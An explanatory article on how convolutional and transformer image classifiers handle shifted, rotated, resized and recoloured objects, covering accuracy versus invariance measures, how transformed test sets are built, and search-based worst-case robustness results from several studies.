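# Test accuracy and invariance in convolutional networks: moved, resized, rotated and recoloured objects

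## What held-out accuracy measures and what invariance requires

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "cup", "dog" or "fire engine". Through most of the 2010s the standard classifier was the convolutional neural network, which has layers of adjustable numbers ("weights") that a training procedure tunes on labelled example images. Newer designs have replaced it in some uses, but much of what researchers know about how classifiers handle moved, resized, rotated and recoloured objects comes from experiments on convolutional networks.

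Developers test a classifier on images that they kept out of training, and its held-out accuracy is the share of those images that it labels correctly. The best network in Recht, Roelofs and colleagues' *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) correctly labelled 98.4% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. That figure does not show that the network will recognise a dog wherever it stands in the frame and however large it appears.

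### Why researchers expected convolution to give invariance

A digital image is a grid of pixels. A convolutional layer moves a filter, a much smaller grid of weights (say five by five), across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies every pixel under the filter by the corresponding weight, adds the products, and writes the sum into a new grid called the feature map. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the filter, so one filter might mark vertical edges and another patches of orange. The layer uses the same 25 weights at every position, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 100 × 100 image needs 10,000. Because the layer reuses the weights, an edge on the left of the image produces the same response as it would on the right, but at a different place on the map. Later layers apply filters to the maps of earlier ones and so respond to larger and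 more complicated patterns.

Other operations shrink the maps. Stride is the step between the positions at which a layer computes its output. At a stride of two, the layer computes its output at every second position in each direction, which produces a quarter as many values as a stride of one. Pooling replaces a small neighbourhood of a map, often two by two, with its largest or average value. Many networks end with global average pooling, which reduces each map to its average. A final layer turns these averages into a score for every category, and the category with the highest score is the predicted label.

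The hope that such a design would be unaffected by position predates modern networks. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, described a pattern recogniser with alternating layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells". S-cells detect features. All the S-cells in one plane have the same input weights and differ only in which part of the image feeds them, so when a pattern moves, a neighbouring S-cell responds instead. Each C-cell collects the outputs of a small group of S-cells and responds strongly if at least one of them does, which makes it insensitive to small movements. Fukushima stacked three such pairs of layers. The planes shrink from 16 × 16 cells to 10 × 10, 8 × 8, 6 × 6, 2 × 2 and finally a single C-cell, which receives input from the entire image.

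Fukushima concluded that the response of the last layer "is not affected by the pattern's position at all", nor by a small change in shape or size. He based this on a computer simulation with five patterns, the digits 0 to 4, on a 16 × 16 field. The network received each digit 20 times, at random positions. With all ten digits, recognition was still possible, but small changes in the settings or in how the digits were presented affected it critically. Fukushima attributed this to the network having too few planes.

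For translation there is an argument as well as a demonstration. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, write r(x) for the response of a feature detector at location x, and say that the response is convolutional if shifting the image by any amount δ shifts the response by the same δ. Now add up the responses over all locations. The shifted image produces the same numbers in different places, so

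Σₓ r(x − δ) = Σₓ r(x).

The responses 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0 sum to 4, and they still sum to 4 when shifted one place to 0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0. Global pooling therefore gives the same result wherever the object is, for any pattern, including patterns that never occurred in training.

The proof holds for a stride of one and for objects that stay inside the frame. With larger strides it can fail because of aliasing, the distortion that occurs when a layer samples a finely detailed signal too coarsely. There is no similar proof for changes in size, rotation or colour, because a filter that matches the handle of an upright cup need not match the same handle when the cup is on its side.

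To cover those cases, developers have relied on data augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies of the training images. Usually the program crops each photograph at a random place and size, then rescales the crop to the network's fixed input size, so the same photograph enters training at many positions and scales. Azulay and Weiss distinguish full invariance, where the output is the same for any pattern and its shifted copy, from partial invariance, where this holds only for patterns that are in the training set or similar to those in it. A stride-one convolutional network with global pooling is fully invariant to translation by construction, whereas augmentation alone gives reason to expect only partial invariance.

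### What held-out accuracy averages over

Write D for the distribution from which the images and their labels (x, y) come, and f(x) for the label that the classifier f predicts. The quantity of interest is the probability of a right answer on a fresh draw,

A(f) = P[f(x) = y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Nobody can compute A(f) directly because D is unknown. Developers estimate it as the fraction of n test images that the network classifies correctly. When the test images are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training images, they form an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test set, and this fraction is an unbiased estimate of A(f).

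Both the estimate and the thing it estimates are averages. Suppose that 99% of the images in D show objects from ordinary views and 1% show them from unusual ones: upside down, say, or tiny in a corner. A classifier gets 96% of the ordinary views right and none of the unusual ones. Its accuracy is

0.99 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9504,

or 95.0%. Total failure on the unusual views has cost it less than one percentage point.

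The same calculation can be reversed to find the lowest accuracy possible on a group of images, given the overall accuracy. If the group makes up a share p of the test set, an overall accuracy of A guarantees an accuracy of at least (A − (1 − p))/p on the group, and guarantees nothing if A is 1 − p or less. For a group that makes up 1% of the test set, overall accuracy must exceed 99% to rule out complete failure, and 99.5% guarantees only 50% accuracy on the group. The CIFAR-10 network with 98.4% accuracy could have failed on every image in any group that makes up 1.6% of the test set or less.

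Sampling noise adds to the difficulty, though less than a standard formula suggests. Hoeffding's inequality, as it appears in Seldin's *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), bounds the gap between the measured and the true error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ the gap is smaller than

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. In the example, the unusual views lower accuracy by 0.96 points, which is within that margin. But Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst case and is loose at high accuracies. Recht and colleagues give exact intervals, and for a network with 95.9% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, the 95% interval runs from 95.5% to 96.3%. With an interval that narrow, someone could detect the 0.96-point shortfall if they had some way of knowing that the classifier should have scored 96.0%.

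Accuracy on D averages over ordinary and unusual views, so it can't distinguish a classifier that gets 95.04% of each right from one that fails on every unusual view but scores 95.04% overall. Reducing sampling noise with a larger test set wouldn't help. Even on a million images, the two scores would agree to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

Sorting the test images by view would reveal the difference. About 100 of 10,000 test images would be unusual, and Hoeffding's margin for 100 images is 13.6 points, far smaller than the gap between 0% and 95%. However, ordinary test sets label the object but not the view, and a view that makes up one in ten thousand images would supply only about one test image. Such views are also likely to be scarce in the training data, so a classifier tends to have had the least training on the images about which its score is least informative. In *When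 Is Accuracy Evidence?*, Gorriz (2026) describes a related difficulty in studies with small samples, such as those in brain imaging, where a given training split may contain very few members of a rare sub-population, or none.

Some views are systematically scarce in photographs because people tend to centre the object, hold the camera level and stand at a convenient distance. This tendency is known as photographer's bias. If a view has zero probability under the distribution D, no i.i.d. test set of any size will contain it, so held-out accuracy does not measure how the network performs on it.

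### Four quantities and a four-image example

Let T stand for a transformation, such as "shift three pixels to the right" or "turn by 20 degrees", and let 𝒯 be the set of transformations that an experimenter allows. A classifier has **invariance** to 𝒯 if

f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x and every T in 𝒯.

**Equivariance** is a property of the internal representation φ(x), for instance the feature maps. It holds if

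φ(Tx) = T′φ(x),

where T′ is a known operation that depends only on T. For a convolutional layer at stride one, T′ is the same shift that the image underwent. Invariance of the representation is the special case in which T′ does nothing, and the little proof about global pooling is a recipe for turning an equivariant representation into an invariant one. Usage varies between authors. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), a study of models that process images together with text, applies "equivariance" to a model's ability to recognise that two images have the same content and also to identify the transformation that separates them.

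The invariance of a network's representation can differ from the invariance of its labels. In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026), the classifier uses only one part of the representation. Altering the unused part changed the representation's measured invariance but left the predicted labels exactly the same. On CIFAR-10, the effect sizes ranged from 0.51 standard deviations for mirror images to 1.18 for cropping and resizing. Measuring a network's inner layers therefore can't replace checking its outputs.

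Exact invariance is a yes-or-no property, and real networks nearly always lack it, so experiments report degrees. **Consistency** is the probability that a randomly chosen transformation leaves the predicted label alone:

C(f) = P[f(Tx) = f(x)], with x drawn from D and T drawn from 𝒯.

The true label y does not occur in the formula. Azulay and Weiss report the complement, 1 − C, under the name "P(Top-1 change)". **Worst-case accuracy** does involve the true label, and it demands a right answer every time:

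W(f) = P[f(Tx) = y for every T in 𝒯].

It can lie far below the average. If 𝒯 contains 100 shifts and the classifier fails on just one of them for each image, its average accuracy over shifts is 99% and its worst-case accuracy is zero. (A relative of this measure records how small a transformation suffices to change the label.)

The table shows how three invented classifiers label four images, each upright and then turned by 20 degrees. Each cell gives the label for the upright image first, then the label for the turned one. Consistency measures whether the two labels match, and worst-case accuracy requires both to be correct.

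| True label | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | cup, cup | cup, bowl | dog, dog |
| dog | dog, dog | dog, dog | dog, dog |
| car | car, car | car, car | dog, dog |
| boat | car, car | car, boat | dog, dog |
| Accuracy, upright | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Accuracy, turned | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Consistency | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 75% | 50% | 25% |

Model R outputs "dog" for everything, so it is perfectly invariant and nearly useless. Consistency alone is therefore never a reason to recommend a model. P and Q have the same accuracy on the upright images and the same accuracy on the turned ones, but turning the images changed half of Q's answers. Q's lucky gain on the boat cancelled its loss on the cup, so an experimenter who compared only the accuracies would conclude that turning the images did no harm to either model.

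If the classifier is right on x and predicts the same label for Tx, it is right on Tx too, so accuracy on transformed images is at least A − (1 − C). High consistency therefore limits how far accuracy can fall. But as Model Q illustrates, average accuracy may drop only slightly even when many predictions change.

### Three ways to make a transformed test set

The easiest method is to use a program to shift, shrink, rotate or recolour the existing test photographs. Each altered image can be paired with an original that has the same object and background, which is necessary for measuring consistency, and the program can alter ten thousand images as easily as ten. However, it cannot show parts of an object that are missing from the photograph, such as the back of a chair, so rotation here means rotation in the plane of the image.

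To turn an object in depth, experimenters render a 3D computer model of it, choosing its pose, its lighting and its distance from a virtual camera. This requires a suitable model for every class in the test. Some changes, such as falling snow, are also hard to render convincingly (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025, *CNS-Bench*).

Their own benchmark uses the remaining method, in which a generative model draws the test images. They start from Stable Diffusion, a program that produces a picture from a text description by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. Earlier benchmarks of this kind could add snow to a scene or leave it out. Dünkel and colleagues wanted to turn the snow up gradually. For each class and each kind of change they trained a small set of additional weights, an adapter, that pushes the picture in the desired direction, and added it to the generator's own weights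 θ in an adjustable amount s:

θ* = θ + s · θ_adapter.

They left the adapter off during the early steps of generation to keep the picture's layout roughly the same while its appearance changed. The published set has 14 style and weather changes at five severity levels, and they tested more than 40 classifiers on it.

The gradual scale, unlike an on/off test, makes it possible to measure an image's failure point, which is the smallest s at which the classifier gets the image wrong. The spread of failure points over a whole test set indicates whether a classifier's accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as s increases. The ranking of the classifiers depended on the kind of change and its severity, so a test at one fixed strength could have put the wrong model first.

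Pushing a generated image strongly toward snow may make the object in it unrecognizable, and misclassifying such an image should not count against a classifier. The group therefore hand-labelled a sample of generated images and built an automatic filter from four similarity checks, discarding an image when two of the four flagged it. The filter caught 88% of the images that no longer showed their intended class and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based on matching images to text caught 90% but discarded 36% of the good ones. It tended to discard the hard images, which made the classifiers look more robust than they were.

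The generated pictures also differ from photographs even without added snow. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, correctly labelled 68% of plain Stable Diffusion pictures and 74% of those from a version tuned to imitate ImageNet more closely. It therefore misclassified about a quarter of these tuned pictures at severity zero, and only the further drop in accuracy measures the effect of snow. *CNS-Bench* illustrates how to build a generated test, but none of its 14 changes is geometric, so its results don't show whether a classifier tolerates shifts or rotations.

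### What can spoil a transformed test

Computed transformations have side effects that are easy to mistake for the effect being studied. Shifting a photograph ten pixels to the right leaves a ten-pixel strip on the left that has to be filled. Filling it with black pixels creates a sharp artificial edge. A cyclic shift fills it with the pixels pushed off the right side, which preserves every pixel but can cut an object in two. A realistic shift, like a slight turn of the camera, brings in new scenery at one edge and loses some at the other, so the two images no longer have the same content.

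Azulay and Weiss addressed the problem by comparing several protocols. In one, they cropped a square from a larger photograph and then moved the crop by a pixel, which loses some of the original picture and makes the two crops differ slightly at the border. In another, they shrank the photograph and placed it on a black canvas, which keeps everything in view but looks unlike most training images (though some ImageNet photographs do have black borders). A one-pixel shift changed the prediction of one version of ResNet-50 for about 6% of images with the moving crop and about 20% with the black canvas. The border may not account for the whole gap, since the pictures on the canvas were also smaller. A good control is to put the same border around the unshifted image and compare.

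Shifting or turning an image can also blur it. A shift by a whole pixel or a turn by 90 degrees only moves the existing values to new positions. But a shift by half a pixel or a turn by 10 degrees puts the new pixels between the old ones, so the program has to interpolate, estimating their values from the neighbours. For example, if a row of pixels alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 and a half-pixel shift averages each neighbouring pair, every new value is 0.5 and the stripes vanish. A classifier that fails on slightly turned images might therefore be failing because of the blur and not the rotation. Testing it on images turned by 10 degrees and then back again separates the two explanations, because those images are still blurred but no longer rotated.

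Shrinking an object permanently removes detail. A picture of a cat reduced from 224 pixels across to 56 keeps one sixteenth of its pixels and may lose the whiskers that identified the animal. Here too, researchers can run a control by shrinking the picture, enlarging it back to its original size, and measuring how much accuracy drops from the loss of detail alone.

The last danger is that a transformation can change the correct label. According to *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026), a rotated, rescaled or sheared image of an object still depicts the same object. This holds for cups and dogs but not for handwritten digits, where a 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9. An experimenter who keeps the label "6" on the turned image will mark a right answer as wrong. Invariance would be a defect here, because a classifier that gives the same output after a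 half turn must mislabel the 6, the 9 or both. Recolouring causes the same problem wherever colour helps to define the class, as with ripe and unripe tomatoes. The transformations in 𝒯 therefore have to suit the categories, and in doubtful cases the only way to check is to show people the transformed images and see whether they still give the original label.

### What the i.i.d. test does establish

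Held-out accuracy can still be a valid measure of expected error, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the conditions for this. The test data must be independent of the models, so that nobody has trained on them; they must be independent draws from one distribution; and there must be enough of them. Under these conditions, the score supports firm conclusions about how often the model will err on new images from that distribution, how it compares with other models on them, and even which training methods produce lower error on that problem. Broader claims, such as claims about image classification in general, need further assumptions and evidence for those assumptions.

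Recht and colleagues tested how well accuracy carries over to new images by building fresh test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collectors' procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed, and each point of advantage on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Absolute accuracy therefore depended on fine details of how people had selected the photographs, but the original test sets were still a good guide to how the models compared. It would be rash to assume the same for transformed images, because the order of the models in *CNS-Bench* shifted with the severity of the change.

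Recht and colleagues also divide the difference between two test scores into three parts. One comes from tuning models to the old test set, another from chance in the new sample, and the third from the difference between the two distributions. They tried to keep the third part small, whereas a transformed test is meant to measure it. The experimenter replaces D with a distribution in which every image has undergone some T, and measures accuracy there.

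A network may score 95% on one distribution and 40% on the other, and both figures are correct. Seldin warns that the usual guarantees no longer hold when new samples come from a different distribution, as when a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* is applied to Twitter. Training does not guarantee accuracy on other distributions either. A standard classifier learns by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its weights to make the correct training labels as probable as possible. According to *Against All Likelihood* (2026), a model that reflects the statistics of its training data is then doing exactly what it should, and invariance is a separate principle that someone has to impose. Anyone who concludes from 95% accuracy on held-out images that a network recognises cups is assuming that it would do about as well on views missing from the test set. Transformed test sets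 can check that assumption.

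## Small rotations and shifts found by search

Testing a classifier on random rotations and shifts is enough to estimate its average accuracy on them, but estimating its worst-case accuracy requires a search for the ones that make it fail. Two projects of the 2010s made such searches systematic. One measured how far an image had to be rotated or shifted before the predicted label changed, and the other counted how often a search within fixed limits found a rotation or shift that caused an error.

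### The smallest transformation that changes the label

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, measured how far they had to transform an image before a classifier changed its label for it. For an image I and a classifier f, their score is

Δ(I; f) = min d(e, τ) / ‖I‖, over all transformations τ for which f(I_τ) ≠ f(I).

Here I_τ is the transformed image, e is the transformation that leaves the image unchanged, and d is a distance between transformations. Dividing by ‖I‖, the overall magnitude of the pixel values, stops bright images from scoring higher just because their pixel values can change more. The classifier's score is the average over many images, and a higher score means more invariance. Like consistency, the score does not measure whether the original label was right.

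It is hard to define the distance between an image and its transformed version, since a shift of two pixels and a rotation of ten degrees have no common unit. Comparing the two images pixel by pixel doesn't work well because once a small object has moved clear of its old position, moving it further changes no more pixels. A short shift and a long shift with a rotation can therefore get the same distance. Fawzi and Frossard instead transform the image in small steps, add up the pixel change at each step, and use the length of the shortest route as the distance.

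To find the minimum, the algorithm searches a grid of transformations with steps of half a pixel for shifts, 9 degrees for rotations and 0.1 for changes of scale. It starts from the unaltered image, visits grid points in order of increasing distance and stops at the first one where the label changes. That point is the nearest failure, to within the grid spacing and some approximation in the distances.

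On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, a convolutional network and a scattering classifier had almost the same error rate, 0.7% and 0.8% respectively. A scattering classifier uses filters fixed in advance by a mathematical design. Its invariance score for shifts was 2.1, compared with 1.7 for the convolutional network, so by this measure it tolerated shifts about a quarter larger. For rotations combined with changes of scale, the convolutional network scored slightly higher, at 1.9 compared with 1.8.

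The same thing happened with three convolutional networks of increasing depth on CIFAR-10. Adding a third layer reduced the error rate only from 25.0% to 22.7% but greatly raised the invariance score. The three-layer network was still fragile, since for images with an average score or less, the original and the copy that the network labelled differently were hard to tell apart by eye.

Training on transformed images can also make a classifier without convolution more invariant. Fawzi and Frossard added randomly shifted, rotated and resized digits to the training data of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. This raised its invariance score by about 50%, to above that of the convolutional network, which had trained without such digits.

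### Fixed limits and three searches

A Manitest score of 1.7 is hard to translate into degrees or pixels, and it doesn't give the share of images that survive a given amount of turning. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, set the limits first and then counted the survivors. (The figures here come from the final version, of 2019.) They turned each image about its centre by an angle θ and then shifted it by δu pixels horizontally and δv pixels vertically, which moves the pixel at (u, v) to

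u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image's width. The shift limit was 3 pixels for MNIST (28 pixels wide) and CIFAR-10 (32 pixels), and 24 pixels for ImageNet (299 pixels). Within those limits, they used three methods to search for a combination of shifts (δu, δv) and rotation (θ) that would make the network misclassify the image.

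Gradient search starts from a random setting and repeatedly adjusts the horizontal shift, vertical shift and angle in the direction that raises the network's loss fastest. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The search took 200 steps, each one hundredth of the allowed range. Worst of ten draws ten settings at random and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Grid search tries every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, a total of 775 settings. The middle of the grid is the unaltered image, so an image that the network already misclassifies counts as a failure.

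The table gives the percentage of test images that each standard network labelled correctly. In the last three columns, an image counts as correct only if the search found no failure.

| Data | Unaltered | One random setting | Gradient search | Worst of ten | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

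The CIFAR-10 network classified 92.6% of the unaltered images correctly, but it classified only 2.8% of the images correctly at every setting on the grid. Its true worst-case accuracy could be lower than 2.8% but not higher, because the network may also fail at settings between the grid points.

Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. With rotations alone, grid accuracy was 71.0% on MNIST, 24.7% on CIFAR-10 and 45.0% on ImageNet, compared with 89.8%, 66.2% and 60.4% with shifts alone. The difference is partly due to the limits set on each, since a 30-degree rotation moves a pixel at the edge of a CIFAR-10 image by about 8 pixels, while the largest shift in either direction is 3 pixels.

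Testing rotations and shifts separately would also have missed many failures. On MNIST, rotations alone caused failures on 29.0% of the images and shifts alone on 10.2%, so at most about 39% failed under one or the other. The combined grid caused failures on 74.0%, so at least a third of the images failed only when rotated and shifted together.

### Why gradient search did worse than ten random tries

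Gradient search had full access to the network but found fewer failures than trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it did no better than trying one. This surprised researchers because gradients are the standard and very effective tool for finding tiny changes to individual pixels that fool a classifier.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the angle and the shift. The plots showed many peaks, most of them low. A gradient gives only the local slope, so a gradient-based search climbs the nearest peak and stops, often at a setting where the network still classifies the image correctly. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction. The search was not limited by its number of steps, since 200 steps of one hundredth of the range are enough to cross the range twice.

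Having so few parameters seems to make it even harder to find the highest loss by climbing from a starting point. An attack on individual pixels in a 299 × 299 colour image can adjust about 268,000 numbers, and earlier researchers had found that the peaks it reaches are all about equally high. A search over rotations and shifts can adjust only three, so it has few ways around a dip in the loss. However, three numbers are few enough for an exhaustive grid search, which would be hopeless for pixels.

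### Failures cluster on particular images

The ImageNet column lends itself to a simple calculation. The network was right on 63.4% of randomly transformed images. If every try on every image were an independent draw at that rate, the share of images that survived ten tries would be

0.634¹⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. In fact 47.8% survived.

Part of the gap arises because the network misclassifies about a quarter of the images even without a transformation, which lowers the random rate. If those are left out (ignoring the occasional image that a transformation corrects), the network correctly classifies about 63.4/76.0 = 83% of the remaining images after a random transformation. If ten such tries were independent, it would be right on all ten for 16% of those images, or 12% of the whole test set. That is still only a quarter of the observed figure, so the failures must be concentrated on particular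 images, with some failing at many settings and others at very few or none.

Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few combinations of rotation and shift that fooled the network, but a significant fraction failed at 20% or more of the grid. An image in that fraction has at most an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of being classified correctly on all ten random tries. For an image that fails at 1% of settings, the chance is 90%, so finding a failure takes something like a grid search. Such images help to explain why accuracy falls from 47.8% with the worst of ten random tries to 31.4% with the full grid.

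The angles that caused errors didn't form a single range. A network could be right at one angle, wrong at a slightly larger one and right again beyond that. Testing only the most extreme rotations would therefore miss failures, because a network that classifies an image correctly at 20 degrees may still misclassify it at 10.

### Whether lost corners explain the failures

Rotating or shifting a photograph pushes part of it out of the frame, and Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty space with black. The network might be failing because an important part of the image is missing, in which case the test provides little evidence about invariance.

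To check whether lost content caused the drop, they surrounded every image with enough black that nothing left the frame. They also trained the networks on images with the same border, so it wasn't new to them at test time. Accuracy still fell sharply, so lost content can't be the main cause. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 73.6% on unaltered images to 15.4% on the grid of rotations and shifts, which is worse than the 31.4% with cropping. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 91.8% to 6.6%.

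The black canvas does seem to matter for shifts on CIFAR-10, though. With shifts alone, grid accuracy was 83.4% on the canvas and 66.2% without it, so much of the apparent damage from shifting came from cropping or from the new edge. On ImageNet the canvas had the opposite effect, and grid accuracy was 28.0% with it and 60.4% without it. The reason isn't obvious, but Azulay and Weiss also saw more predictions change on a black canvas in their one-pixel tests.

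Black corners could themselves cause errors. When Engstrom and colleagues filled the corners with a mirror image of the picture instead, the standard CIFAR-10 network still scored only 5.4% on the grid. The filling mattered more for networks trained on rotated and shifted copies. One trained on copies with black corners scored 59.9% on a grid with black corners and 40.6% on a grid with mirrored ones. Some of what it had learned was evidently specific to black corners, so a test that used only black corners would have overstated its invariance.

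### Training on the worst of ten

The obvious remedy is to augment the training data with random rotations and shifts from the same range as the test. This raised grid accuracy on MNIST from 26.0% to 95.8% and worked fairly well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised grid accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10 points. The augmented ImageNet network was more accurate on randomly transformed images (68.6%) than on unaltered ones (66.0%), presumably because it had seen almost no upright, centred photographs in training.

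Ordinary ImageNet training already includes some augmentation through random crops. When Engstrom and colleagues removed the crops, grid accuracy fell from 31.4% to 16.5%. So augmentation improves worst-case accuracy, but only to a limited extent.

One likely reason is that augmentation trains for the average. Write L for the loss and T for a randomly chosen transformation. Augmentation adjusts the weights to reduce

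the average over images x and transformations T of L(f(Tx), y).

A setting that fools the network but makes up one part in 775 of the range adds very little to this average. Worst-case accuracy calls for reducing a different quantity,

the average over images x of the largest L(f(Tx), y) for any allowed T.

Running the full grid on every training image would make training hundreds of times slower, and gradient search is too unreliable to replace it. Engstrom and colleagues instead used the worst of ten random transformations. Each time an image came up in training, they drew ten transformations, ran the network on all ten, and updated the weights using only the one with the highest loss. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, where normal training takes one of each, so training took about six times as long.

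They also tried voting, which doesn't change the training. The program makes several copies of the input image, randomly turns each by up to 15 degrees and shifts it by up to 5% of its size, and outputs the label that the network gives most often. The table shows the results, in per cent, for networks trained on transformations from the same range as the test.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | CIFAR-10, grid with voting | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid | ImageNet, grid with voting |
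|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 76.0 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| Augmentation | 90.0 | 58.9 | 69.7 | 66.0 | 32.9 | 44.5 |
| Worst of ten | 91.3 | 69.2 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 52.8 | 56.5 |

Worst-of-ten training raised ImageNet grid accuracy by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered images, and adding voting raised it further, to about 56%. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 81.5% when the training range was slightly wider (40 degrees and 4 pixels).

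Voting is less reliable when the network was not trained on rotated images. It lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images from 92.6% to 80.4%, and the standard MNIST network's grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%. Even the best ImageNet combination was about 18 points less accurate on the grid than on unaltered images. A separate literature covers networks with rotation built into their structure.

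### Why resistance to pixel noise did not carry over

Most research on fooling classifiers has studied pixel noise, where an attacker can change every pixel by up to a small amount ε and chooses the changes to cause a mistake. The standard defence, adversarial training, generates such images throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. One might expect this to make the network more robust in general.

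Engstrom and colleagues found that noise-trained networks were not robust to small rotations and shifts. Their noise-trained MNIST network scored 1.2% on the grid, far below the standard network's 26.0%. Nearly all the extra weakness was to shifts. With shifts alone it scored 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the standard network, while the two scored about the same with rotations alone. On CIFAR-10 the noise-trained network scored 6.0%, slightly better than the standard one but still close to zero.

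A small shift can change individual pixel values a lot. If a row of pixels is 0, 0, 1, 1, with 0 for black and 1 for white, moving it one place to the right and filling with black gives 0, 0, 0, 1, which changes the third pixel by 1. A typical noise limit for MNIST allows each pixel to change by at most ε = 0.3, so a shifted digit lies far outside the set of images that noise training covers, although it looks almost the same to a person.

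A network's defence against noise can fail against shifts. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found that the first layer of a noise-trained MNIST network had learned to filter out any pixel value below a threshold ε. Most pixels in a digit image are black, and the noise can't lift them over that threshold. A shift can turn black pixels fully white, so the threshold doesn't filter out the change.

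Tramèr and Boneh also offer a reason why the two kinds of robustness might conflict. They imagine a simple classification problem in which each image has one pixel that reveals the class strongly and a great many others that each reveal it very faintly. Small noise can reverse all the faint clues at once, so a noise-resistant classifier has to rely on the strong pixel. A shift or rotation can move the strong pixel to any of N places and hide it among the others. A classifier that resists shifts therefore has to ignore those places and rely on the faint clues, which are exactly what noise destroys. For this problem they prove that the average of the two error rates, under noise and under shifts and rotations, is at least

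1/2 − O(1/√N),

where the second term shrinks as N grows. With two classes, guessing gives an error rate of 1/2, so for large N no classifier does much better than guessing on the two combined.

The trade-off is milder on real images. On MNIST, a network trained only on noise got 91.4% under noise and almost 0% under rotations and shifts, while one trained only on rotations and shifts got 94.6% under those and 0% under noise. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on whichever attack was worse for each image, it got 89.6% under noise and 85.6% under rotations and shifts. It survived both attacks on 83.8% of images, compared with the 91.4% possible if the two kinds of robustness were fully compatible. On CIFAR-10, the network survived both on 65.7% of images, compared with a possible 71.0%. The trade-off is therefore moderate, and noise-trained networks seem to fail under rotations and shifts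 more because of what they trained on than because the two kinds of robustness are deeply incompatible.

Mixing the two attacks undid some of the gain. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split its budget between them, for example by combining half the permitted rotation and shift with half the permitted noise. The accuracy of the jointly trained networks fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

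### Worst-case accuracy in later networks

Since 2019, researchers have designed networks that are almost unaffected by one artificial kind of small shift. Rotations, alone or combined with shifts, remain a problem, and much of the recent work on them reports only average accuracy.

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes the broadest comparison. Its program, GeoRobust, replaces the fixed grid with one that becomes finer where failures are likely. It divides the range of settings into boxes and computes the network's margin at the centre of each. The margin is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so a negative margin means a mistake. If the margin can't change faster than some slope K, the lowest margin in a box of size σ is no less than the centre's margin minus Kσ.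 Nobody knows K in advance, so the program subdivides every box that could contain the lowest margin for some value of K, and repeats.

Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet networks with combinations of rotations up to 20 degrees, shifts up to about 22 pixels and scale changes up to 10%. Several of the networks were vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to the others.

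| Network | Unaltered | Worst setting found |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (convolutional) | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 78.4% | 54.0% |
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 80.0% | 54.2% |
| Swin (transformer) | 80.2% | 34.6% |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches (transformer) | 81.4% | 41.2% |
| BEiT, large (transformer) | 85.6% | 65.6% |

Swin and ResNet-101 differ in accuracy by 0.2 points on unaltered images and by almost 20 in the worst case, which repeats Fawzi and Frossard's finding on a much larger scale. Changing to a transformer didn't solve the problem, and adversarial training on pixel noise raised one network's worst-case accuracy only from 28.2% to 30.6%.

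Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks are more robust, which holds within some families. But ResNet-50 beat ten of the 13 networks with more parameters in their list, and the networks also differed in how they were trained. ResNet-50's 54.0% isn't evidence of progress since Engstrom and colleagues' 31.4%, because Wang and colleagues permitted smaller rotations.

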